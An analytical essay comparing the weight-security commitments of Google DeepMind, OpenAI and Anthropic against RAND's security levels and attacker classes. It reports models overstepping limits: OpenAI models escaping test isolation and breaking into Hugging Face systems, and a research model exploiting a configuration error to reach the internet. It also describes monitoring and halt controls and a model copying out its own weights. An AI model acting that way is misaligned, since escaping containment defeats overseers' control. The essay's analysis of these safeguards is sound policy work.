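Google's level 2+ starts from RAND's level 2, which does not cover insiders, and adds measures against them and against outsiders who have plenty of resources but do not work for a state. Google offers these as examples of what it may include:

- a team dedicated to insider risk
- background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
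- isolated environments, or sandboxes, for processing untrusted inputs
- exercises in which testers imitate well-resourced attackers, including advanced persistent threats
- active searches for intruders, with a team ready to respond at any hour

These are substantial additions. A member of the research group GovAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new level especially valuable now that people increasingly see insiders as a serious risk to AI companies.

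RAND, however, puts insiders and well-resourced criminals in OC3, the class of attackers that level 3 is meant to stop. Google names much the same attackers at level 2+ without adopting level 3's goal that the system can likely thwart them. It says only that the extra measures address the risks these attackers pose. Level 2+ is therefore meant to address the risk from a crew of ten professional hackers, but Google does not say how likely its defenses should be to keep such a crew out.

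According to a footnote, Google would add measures at level 3 to prevent unilateral access, harden its infrastructure and stop data from leaving. At level 2+, it could vet a researcher thoroughly and have an insider-risk team watching for trouble, but still let the researcher open the weights without a colleague's approval.

Google does not name states among the attackers for security level 2+. Practicing against advanced persistent threats, which often work for governments, should make a state's attack harder, but Google does not say the aim is to stop one.

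### AI research: where states come into scope

Google reserves its highest security levels for models that speed up AI research itself. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which introduced these levels, explained that the uncontrolled spread of such models could make it much harder for society to manage and adapt to the pace of AI development. Most dangerous capabilities would help a thief with one kind of harm, but a thief who stole a model with this one might be able to use it to build a better model and acquire the other capabilities too.

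Google recommends no more than level 3 for models that merely accelerate research. It expects most of the acceleration to come from models built into a company's working systems, so someone who stole just the weights would get only part of the benefit.

Google has also changed what triggers that level. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it could be used, or had been used, to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, Google removed the example, and a model now reaches the threshold only after someone has used it to accelerate AI development. In principle, a thief could steal a model that Google still protected at a lower level and be the first to use it that way. This is less likely if, as Google expects, no other group puts significantly more effort into AI research than Google does, but a well-funded state might.

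In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. This suggests the model had not triggered the recommendation for level 3, let alone level 4.

Google recommends level 4 once a model can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI capabilities. "Any team" could mean one such team or all of them, and the difference might amount to many months of progress. Google doesn't recommend security against states until this point, when, by its own account, a thief could quickly reach much more powerful abilities. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that the security it had in mind would take time to build, so a developer would have to begin well before its model crossed the threshold.

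In this domain, Google also considers that the model itself might try to copy its own weights out. Measures that stop a person from copying the weights would also hinder the model, although Google notes that RAND did not design its scale for that case.

### Three ways to pass on security

A model that has reached a Critical Capability Level does not always need the level of security in the table. Under version 3.1, Google accepts the security of such a model, both for release and for further development, if any one of these conditions holds:

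- Google has protected the weights to the recommended level.
- Google otherwise judges the security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks.
- Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

For a model that Google keeps private, open release is irrelevant, and the alternative to the recommended level is the condition about matching others.

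Google introduced that condition in version 3.0. In version 2.0, it had already said it might adjust a level if similar models were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 also changed this comparison, so that a lower level might suffice if similar public models had weaker security, whether or not they had proved harmless.

Both passages are based on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other models already pose. If thieves can steal an equally capable model from a rival with weaker security, expensive defenses at Google do the public little good. Google DeepMind called this a collective-action problem, in which one company's security has much less social value unless other companies adopt similar protections.

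How much value one company's security loses depends on how careless the others are. Suppose three companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance of at least one theft is about 27 percent. If one company made theft impossible, the chance would fall to 19 percent, a worthwhile reduction. If each company's chance were 80 percent, the same step would only lower the total from 99 percent to 96. In either case, a determined thief who needs only one copy may still get it by choosing the easiest target. So Google's argument is strong if its rivals are very careless, but it gives little reason to relax security if they are fairly careful.

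The condition is also looser than this argument requires. Google does not say whether its model's security must match that of the best-protected similar model, a typical one or the worst-protected, or that the other model must belong to another company. If every developer adopted the same rule, each could meet it by matching the others without any of them reaching the recommended level.

The condition's effect depends on how secure other companies are. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis from 2026, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3. If that is right, a Google that matched its rivals would exceed 2+ and meet level 3, so the condition would make no difference in the first four rows of the table. It would matter in the last row, where a model that could automate a research team's work should have level 4 security. If rivals had similar models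 at level 3, Google could match them and proceed. Level 3 is not designed to stop states, so the condition could remove states from scope in the only row that includes them.

### How much of this binds Google

Google describes the levels as the minimum that the whole field of frontier AI should apply, and says its own security may often exceed them. It also says that the levels will work only if the entire field adopts them, and that they are of limited use to society otherwise. In version 2.0, Google also warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on what other developers did. It removed that warning in version 3.0, which introduced the condition about matching similar models.

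Because Google adopted RAND's goals rather than RAND's benchmarks, it can decide how to reach each level. In version 3.1, Google adds that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific measures, based on the threats at that time. This makes some sense, because a list of defenses from 2024 may not suit the attackers of 2027. But it also means Google may not know in advance exactly what its recommendation will require.

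The wording on pauses has weakened too. In version 1.0, Google said that if its security was not ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to ensure that no model reached a Critical Capability Level without appropriate protection. In version 2.0, it said only that its response might include a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such provision. The three conditions still cover further development, so Google would presumably have to stop developing a model that failed all of them, but it does not say so explicitly.

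Google made its framework firmer in version 3.1 by deleting the words "for example" before its conditions for accepting a model's risk. Those words had allowed for other conditions in version 3.0. But the condition about adequate security still gives only an example of what counts as adequate, so Google could find its security adequate on other grounds.

It is also unclear who would make that judgment. In version 2.0 Google named three internal councils that might review its plans, but it now refers only to "the appropriate governance function." GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticized the new governance section for not saying who decides what, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also found that Google still relied on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Even so, it called version 3.1 a meaningful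 improvement and said that Google now "commits to" a higher security standard. Google's own word is "recommend," and the difference matters because there are two other ways to pass.

California's Senate Bill 53 gives the framework some legal force by requiring large developers to comply with the policies they publish. Google would violate its policy if it released a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level without assessing the model's security. But it could protect the model below the recommended level and still comply, as long as it had judged that security adequate. The framework therefore requires Google to assess its security but doesn't require it to be able to stop any particular attacker.

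## OpenAI: a list of controls rather than a list of attackers

OpenAI's safety frameworks describe the defenses that protect its models' weights, such as encryption, access logs and outside audits. OpenAI publishes no list of attackers like Anthropic's and no numbered security levels like Google's, so readers have to guess which attackers these defenses are meant to stop.

### From the beta to version 2

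OpenAI released its first *Preparedness Framework*, labeled a beta, in December 2023. In it, OpenAI promised to tighten security by the time a model reached High risk, so that nobody could get around its other safeguards by exfiltrating the model. This might mean restricting access to a named group of people, running the model only in restricted environments and giving information security a higher priority. OpenAI's security team would choose and implement the controls. The company did not say who might attempt the exfiltration.

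In version 2, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI expanded this short passage into a two-page list of controls and required them for any model with High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must have appropriate security while it develops such a model, whereas most safeguards against misuse need to be ready only before release.

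### The sixteen controls for High capability

The list contains sixteen controls in six groups. OpenAI introduces it by saying its security practices are designed to protect against "external and internal adversaries."

| Group | Controls | What OpenAI says about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Work out how adversaries could reach or misuse the model; review that analysis regularly; use it to decide where controls should go | Threats are "external and internal" |
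| Defense in depth | Build several overlapping barriers, including physical security and encryption; follow "zero trust" principles, which means checking users and devices even inside the company's network | Nothing |
| Access management | Give people only the access their jobs require; make them log in with multi-factor authentication from company-managed devices | Nothing |
| Development and supply chain | Review and test code; approve and record changes to systems; vet suppliers and software libraries | Nothing |
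| Operations | Monitor systems around the clock; patch known flaws; hire or train testers to attack the company's own systems | Tests should prepare it for "emerging threats" |
| Auditing | Bring in outside auditors; share findings internally and summarize them publicly; have management oversee the program | Controls should withstand "identified threats," which OpenAI does not identify |

Taken literally, OpenAI's phrase "external and internal adversaries" covers every class of attacker on RAND's scale, from a hobbyist trying out stolen passwords to an intelligence agency with a thousand people working on the theft. But OpenAI says only that its practices are designed to protect against these adversaries. It doesn't say how likely those practices should be to succeed, so it has not promised to stop any class of attacker.

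The individual controls don't establish which attackers OpenAI's security must stop, either. Access to a High model "may require additional approvals," whereas RAND's benchmark for level 3 calls for more than one person to approve sensitive actions. OpenAI says several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure, but an employee can copy weights without changing any infrastructure. The patching control covers known flaws. For unknown ones, OpenAI relies on its other barriers and on testing.

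Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI does describe dangerous people, but as users of the model, such as professional hackers who automate their attacks and terrorists who ask a model to help them debug a biological weapon. Anthropic started from people like these and asked which of them its security had to stop, which OpenAI never does.

OpenAI also requires the same security controls in all three areas, although the likely thieves differ. A terrorist group might want a model that helps with biology, but a rival company or a government would have more use for one that works like a research engineer. For a model with High capability in self-improvement, these controls are the only safeguard OpenAI requires. Google recommends a higher security level for models that accelerate AI research than for models that help with weapons.

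OpenAI probably has named its attackers internally. Under version 2, it must identify the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure the safeguards and how well they must perform. It says it follows a similar method for security, using "the relevant security threat models." Threat models are hard to write without some idea of who is attacking. But OpenAI has not published them, and it gives fewer details about testing security than about testing other safeguards. For misuse, it suggests measuring how often testers succeed with a given amount of resources, which is close to how RAND distinguishes its attackers, but its security list has no equivalent measure.

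OpenAI has been somewhat more forthcoming outside its frameworks. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* says that "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" pursue AI technology and that OpenAI defends against them every day. The quoted phrase sounds like a reference to states, though it would also fit some companies. The statement is evidence that OpenAI takes such attackers seriously, but it does not commit the company to any standard of protection.

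### The governance framework of May 2026

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document has a short section on security, in which OpenAI lists these measures:

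- For unreleased weights, it uses encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one party and detailed logs. It also controls and inspects physical access to the machines.
- For software that can reach the weights, it limits use to authorized staff, reviews their permissions regularly and restricts the rate of access.
- Against insiders, it screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default.
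- To check these measures, it uses internal and external testers, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification.

OpenAI states some of these controls more firmly than it did in version 2. It now lists approval by more than one party among the measures that protect the weights, whereas in 2025 it said only that access might require additional approvals. Restricting outgoing traffic also makes it harder for anyone to remove a large file.

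In its safety framework, OpenAI gives insiders a heading but names no outside attackers. It does not vary security with a model's abilities, although the framework sorts models into three tiers of danger for cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and calls its list of controls non-exhaustive.

The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It probably refers to any weights OpenAI has not made public, including those of models customers already use through ChatGPT. But it could refer only to the weights of models OpenAI has not yet launched, in which case the measures would not cover the models its customers use most.

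Under the EU's code of practice, one of the sets of rules that OpenAI's May document is meant to satisfy, companies are to define a security goal that specifies the threat actors they intend to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The goals in the May document concern what OpenAI wants to protect, such as model weights and customer data. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the framework it maintains under the code, so the fuller version may name the attackers it intends to stop.

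OpenAI designates this document, not the *Preparedness Framework*, as the one that California's law requires it to publish and follow. Its clearest legal obligation is therefore to follow this document, which is the vaguer of the two.

### The case for listing controls

A list of attackers can go out of date quickly. Anthropic and Google both distinguish criminals from states partly by what they can do, but AI models are changing what criminals can do. If a gang can use a model to find zero-days, a company that planned for criminals in 2024 may face criminals in 2026 whose capabilities are much closer to an intelligence agency's. Encrypting the weights and requiring a second person's approval remain useful whoever the attacker is.

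OpenAI also avoids promises it may not be able to keep. Anthropic listed corporate espionage teams as in scope, and a year later it was arguing over whether that category included the companies whose data centers it used. OpenAI can add defenses without first settling such questions.

Auditors know how to check a company against ISO 27001, and a SOC 2 Type II report covers both how the company designed its controls and how they worked over a period of months. OpenAI says that its practices also align with NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. RAND's levels have no comparable network of auditors, so an outsider may reasonably trust a modest, audited claim more than an ambitious, unaudited one.

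These are good reasons to publish controls, but they don't explain why OpenAI leaves out the attackers, since it could publish both. An auditor can confirm that two people approve each request to access the weights, but that doesn't show whether a gang could bribe both of them. RAND had already observed that general security frameworks let each organization decide how much protection it needs, and OpenAI has reserved that decision for itself.

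Secrecy is an even weaker reason for not naming attackers. A capable intelligence agency would probably find out how good OpenAI's defenses were by probing them, although an announcement that OpenAI did not expect to stop states might encourage some of them to try. OpenAI also already publishes details that would help such an agency plan. Knowing that a company encrypts its weights and restricts outgoing traffic is more useful to a thief than knowing which attackers the company worries about. A broad statement, for example that High models need protection from criminal groups but not yet from targeted state operations, would give away very little.

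### A requirement that is hard to fail

OpenAI's overall test is whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not say how low the probability of such harm must be. Its leadership decides that case by case, though the board can reverse the decision.

If a criminal gang stole the weights of a High model, the theft would not show that OpenAI had failed to meet its security requirement, because the requirement specifies neither an attacker nor a probability. OpenAI could reply that it had all sixteen controls in place and had judged the remaining risk acceptable. It might be right, since a low risk is not zero. The same theft from a model under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard would count strongly against Anthropic, which had said the model would be highly protected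 against such gangs, though people could still argue about the details.

This criticism applies less to the individual controls. OpenAI would plainly break its policy if it let staff log in without multi-factor authentication, or left nobody on call at night to respond to intrusions. Any outsider can check whether it publishes summaries of its security findings, as it has promised. In this respect, version 2 resembles the list of controls that critics were sorry to see Anthropic drop in 2024. But other items, such as embracing zero trust principles, leave much room for interpretation. A company could also implement every control on the list and still lose its weights to a competent criminal group.

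OpenAI is stricter than Google about letting other developers' safeguards affect its own requirements. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Google may accept security that only matches that of similar models, and it does not promise an announcement. If OpenAI's exception covers security as well as safeguards against misuse, as it seems to, it gives OpenAI's security one outside point of comparison, another company's defenses, which may be poor.

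### Development without a Critical standard

Version 2 lists no security controls for Critical capability, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability.

On its face, this was stronger than anything in Google's framework, because OpenAI would stop work until it had decided which attackers to guard against. But version 2 also says that Critical models need safeguards that sufficiently minimize risk during development, which implies that work can continue once those safeguards exist. OpenAI did not say whether it had to publish the Critical standard, or who would decide that the standard was good enough to end a halt.

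Astra, the first model to test this provision, came close to the threshold before OpenAI had updated the framework. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that it was unclear which flaws the phrase "of all severity levels" in this definition would have to include.

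OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and allowed the rest to continue. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework's requirement is to "halt," not to slow down. OpenAI's best defense is that it did not yet know whether Astra was Critical. It could also argue that the new requirements amounted to the missing standard, although it had published only a brief outline of them.

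OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) said that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. OpenAI said its largest planned run was still on hold and that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to bring its new safeguards together. It restarted the large run on August 28, before publishing a revision.

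### Astra reaches Critical

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the company's first such rating for any model. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to break out and run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

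A stolen copy of such a model would be valuable to many of the attackers on RAND's scale. In 2024, RAND's experts doubted that a criminal syndicate would have a ready supply of zero-days. But a syndicate with a copy of Astra and enough computing power to run it might produce them as needed.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards minimized the risk enough to release it. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software would screen requests and monitor high-risk accounts, and only selected users would get the most advanced cyber abilities.

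Almost all of this depends on people using Astra through OpenAI, so it would do little against a thief with the weights. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra therefore relies heavily on the assumption that nobody steals them. But OpenAI discusses only two routes to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking harmful actions on its own. A thief would presumably count as a malicious user, yet none of the protections OpenAI describes against malicious users are meant to stop theft.

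The August 7 announcement included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the stricter controls. OpenAI did not explain what it had enhanced or which attackers the new protections were meant to stop.

### Keeping the model in

Most of OpenAI's other security changes in 2026 concerned a different danger, that of its own models escaping isolation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that during internal tests, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI introduced stronger isolation for programs that models write and run, and arranged its networks so that a single breach should not open a path to the internet. It also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, which it estimated would add roughly 20 percent to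 the computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how these safeguards change as a model moves from research to employee use and then public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape. Its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

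Some of these barriers would also hinder a human thief. Terabytes of weights would be hard to send out of a training system with no route to the internet, and a thief who broke into one part of the network would have more trouble reaching the rest.

But a model trying to escape starts inside an isolated environment with few permissions, while a person trying to break in may start with an administrator's password or a job at one of OpenAI's suppliers. Monitoring a model's reasoning won't reveal what a human intruder is planning, and stopping its output doesn't prevent someone from copying the model's weights. If OpenAI's models repeatedly fail to get out, that is encouraging evidence about containment, but it is little evidence about whether a criminal gang could get in.

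The November document comes closest to discussing theft when it covers distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed account in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI investigates users who appear to be copying its models this way, and that it monitors the models its employees use for attempts to take data out or send confidential information to unauthorized destinations. Distillation imitates a model without taking its weights, and the internal monitoring is for misconduct by the models themselves. Neither account of the document mentions a group of thieves that OpenAI's weight security must stop.

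On November 2, OpenAI also announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defenses. Such an exercise could show how OpenAI would fare against a particular class of attacker if OpenAI gave the testers a budget and deadline to match that class and published the result. The announced search is useful, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how strong an attacker the defenses should withstand.

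As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its promised revision of the *Preparedness Framework*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it said it was working on a framework to codify its new practices for training models safely. In November it still used the High and Critical ratings, and it rated its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* specifies no security controls for models at that level, and OpenAI has not said publicly which attackers must be unable to steal them.

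## Anthropic since 2026: security against states as a recommendation to the whole industry

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had never publicly specified the security that its most dangerous models would need. On February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it dropped its promise of ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop states. Anthropic still thinks developers should protect such models from states, but it now recommends this to the whole industry instead of committing to do it alone.

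### A plan and a recommendation

The new policy centers on a table in which each row starts with a capability threshold. One column summarizes what Anthropic plans to do about models that reach that threshold, whatever other companies do. The next column lists what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following these recommendations itself.

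Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, still appeared to be the latest in early December. The revisions redefined two of the thresholds but did not change the recommendations about theft, which appear in three rows of the table.

| Capability threshold | Whom a stolen model must not make more dangerous | Recommended weight security | Anthropic's own plan |
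|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: can replace scarce, world-leading expertise | Threat actors, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Roughly RAND SL4, depending on the attackers | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses of the model |
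| Automated research: can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers | Anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states | Roughly RAND SL4, depending on the attackers | Research on extreme security; logging and monitoring of its internal AI development |

Anthropic asks less of the industry than of itself for non-novel weapons. It expects other developers to need precautions against opportunistic thieves, such as central control over outside applications and software updates. Holden Karnofsky argued in November 2025 that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough at this level.

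A developer must also be able to make a strong argument that a theft would not make small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A criminal gang of ten that spends months on one company is a small team, but its attack isn't opportunistic. A developer that took only the suggested precautions could lose its weights to such a gang, so it would struggle to make that argument.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are also supposed to stop organized criminals, but the policy no longer lists the attackers they cover. The removed list included "corporate espionage teams," a phrase Oliver Habryka had asked Anthropic to clarify. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a separate set of safety goals, repeats the aim of being highly protected against "most attackers" but omits the lists that used to explain "most."

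The change matters more for novel weapons. Since version 3.3, of May 26, 2026, the threshold for these weapons has been whether a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programs could use a model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Without the model, the team would have to recruit such a specialist to develop a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse.

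Anthropic once expected to need ASL-4 at the comparable threshold. It now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, which would presumably do little to stop someone from running a stolen copy. A stolen model would now make even well-funded teams with expert staff more dangerous. Anthropic's recommendation to the industry reflects this, but its own plan does not.

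A model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also reaches the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Version 3.4 clarified that Anthropic's threshold depends on the actual pace of progress. If AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but a shortage of something else kept overall progress steady, the threshold would not be met. This is a sensible way to detect runaway progress but a poor measure of what a thief would gain, because a state that didn't face the same shortage could steal the model and speed up its own progress.

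The table has no row for cyberattacks, so a model like OpenAI's Astra would not need SL4 just because it might supply a thief with zero-days. GovAI noticed that the rewrite removed cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed for investigation, and guessed that Anthropic considered them unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Attackers outside the regime

SL4 is only Anthropic's estimate of what these models will need. Anthropic wants developers to defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible regime that enforces its recommendations. Companies and governments inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

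Suppose an American company and a European company both belong to such a regime, and inspectors check them regularly. If the European company stole the American company's weights, it would be committing a crime, but it would still have to safeguard the stolen model as strictly as its own. The same applies in reverse, so neither company needs security strong enough to stop the other.

A state outside the regime could remove the safeguards and use the model however it liked, so both companies need to stop it from stealing the weights. If the strongest attack it could plausibly mount is an OC4 operation, they need SL4. If that state later joins and other members can verify its compliance, the strongest attacker left might be a crime syndicate, and SL3 might be enough.

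The condition gives developers a financial reason to want more countries in the regime. It could also settle the argument about Anthropic's cloud hosts, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft would no longer count as threats if they had to follow the same rules. But no such regime exists yet, and Anthropic doesn't say who would decide whether one was credible, even though a government could sign an agreement and let its intelligence agency keep stealing weights.

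The condition also fits poorly with the recommended level. For automated research, Anthropic wants a strong argument that a theft would not help even teams backed by "top-tier states." But SL4 is meant to stop only such states' standard operations, and they might well give top priority to stealing a model that could automate AI research. If a leading state stayed outside the regime, Anthropic's rule would seem to require SL5.

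### What Anthropic plans to do itself

Anthropic's plan for automated research relies on the goals in the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and does not include a security level. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments. It says it will report whether it meets them and will try not to make a goal easier just because it is failing to reach it. The goals below bear most directly on security and are listed with their results as of October 19, 2026.

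| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met; Anthropic began two |
| First phase of a project to simulate work under extreme security | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | Broadly met, with little work on physical security |
| Prototype for checking which weights produced a model's output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
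| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Not yet due; Anthropic added data-center and platform security |

The moonshot projects are for a time when the world's best-resourced attackers may target Anthropic. In one, the company simulated working on isolated networks with a few limited remote connections. It postponed the first phase in May to put the resources into more ordinary security improvements, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of completed or changed goals. By then it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

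By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had also begun to put some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future." RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes a completely isolated network, so this work is useful preparation for defending against state attackers, but simulating isolation doesn't protect the weights that Anthropic uses every day.

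The other moonshot project would help Anthropic notice if an attacker had secretly altered or replaced a model. The company now digitally signs all internal traffic to and from its models. The signatures have already exposed one harmless glitch, but they would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

Anthropic thinks its models could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027." It expects to have met most of its goals by then, including the moonshot projects and the monitoring of its own AI development, but it does not name the broad list of security improvements due in July 2027. Anthropic could therefore have a model that calls for SL4 under its own recommendation months before it finishes those improvements. It also has not said publicly that finishing them would bring it to SL4, although it withholds some details of the Roadmap from the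 public to avoid helping attackers.

Security against states may still be far off. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below RAND's level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

### The argument against acting alone

Anthropic justifies the rewrite by citing a collective-action problem, in which the danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. If one developer stops work to build better defenses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections determine how fast the technology advances. The developer that stopped also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

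In its February announcement, Anthropic also said that its thresholds had been harder to use than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. This uncertainty left the company with a weak case for asking rivals or governments to act, while American politics was turning against regulation.

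According to GovAI's account of the company's reasoning, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic considered defining the higher standards to be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine their purpose.

Finally, Anthropic argued that one company might be unable to meet the higher standards, citing SL5, which RAND had called "currently not possible." But Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, so the example doesn't show that one company couldn't reach the recommended level.

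The collective-action argument is also weaker for theft than for other risks, because a company may lose its lead to a rival state that steals its weights as well as by pausing alone. Anthropic's fear of falling behind is therefore a reason to invest in security, even though it is also a reason not to pause development for it.

### What Anthropic gave up

GovAI's analysts disliked the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They thought this made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators.

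GovAI also thought Anthropic had lost a way to warn governments. If Anthropic had stopped work because it could not protect a model, the cost to its business would have shown that it took the danger seriously. Anthropic can now publish a Risk Report, a regular assessment of its models, in which it finds the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway. GovAI expected such a report to cause much less alarm than stopping work. It worried, too, that companies that had copied Anthropic's earlier policy would weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

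The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he found almost no meaningful commitments about which models Anthropic would release. As he read it, Anthropic would have to make a good argument for safety but would also decide what counted as a good argument.

One reply is that the old promise was weaker than it looked. In version 2.0, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, admitted in *responsible scaling policy v3* that people could easily have taken the policy to mean "binding ourselves to the mast," but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it.

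GovAI came to prefer the new version on balance. Its analysts had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and feared that it would use the exception and play down the extra risk from its models. They thought it better for the company to admit what it would not do alone. They also noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing protections. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must now approve the Risk Report if the company goes ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar risks.

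This is a good defense of Anthropic's honesty, but the rewrite also changed what happens by default. As GovAI observed, Anthropic used to start from strict future standards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Companies reveal little about their security, so Anthropic may often be unable to tell whether these conditions are met. In that case the old policy favored ASL-4, although that standard was undefined, while the new one favors ASL-3.

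GovAI also argued in March 2026 that if Anthropic needed other companies to act, it should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since published more detailed proposals. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to protect their whole development environment from outside and inside threats, test their defenses and share details with a government agency on request. Anthropic names well-resourced states among the attackers, but its outline of the security requirement sets no level such as SL4. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) also classes the theft of weights as a critical safety incident.

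### What would restore the stricter standard

In an appendix, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors:

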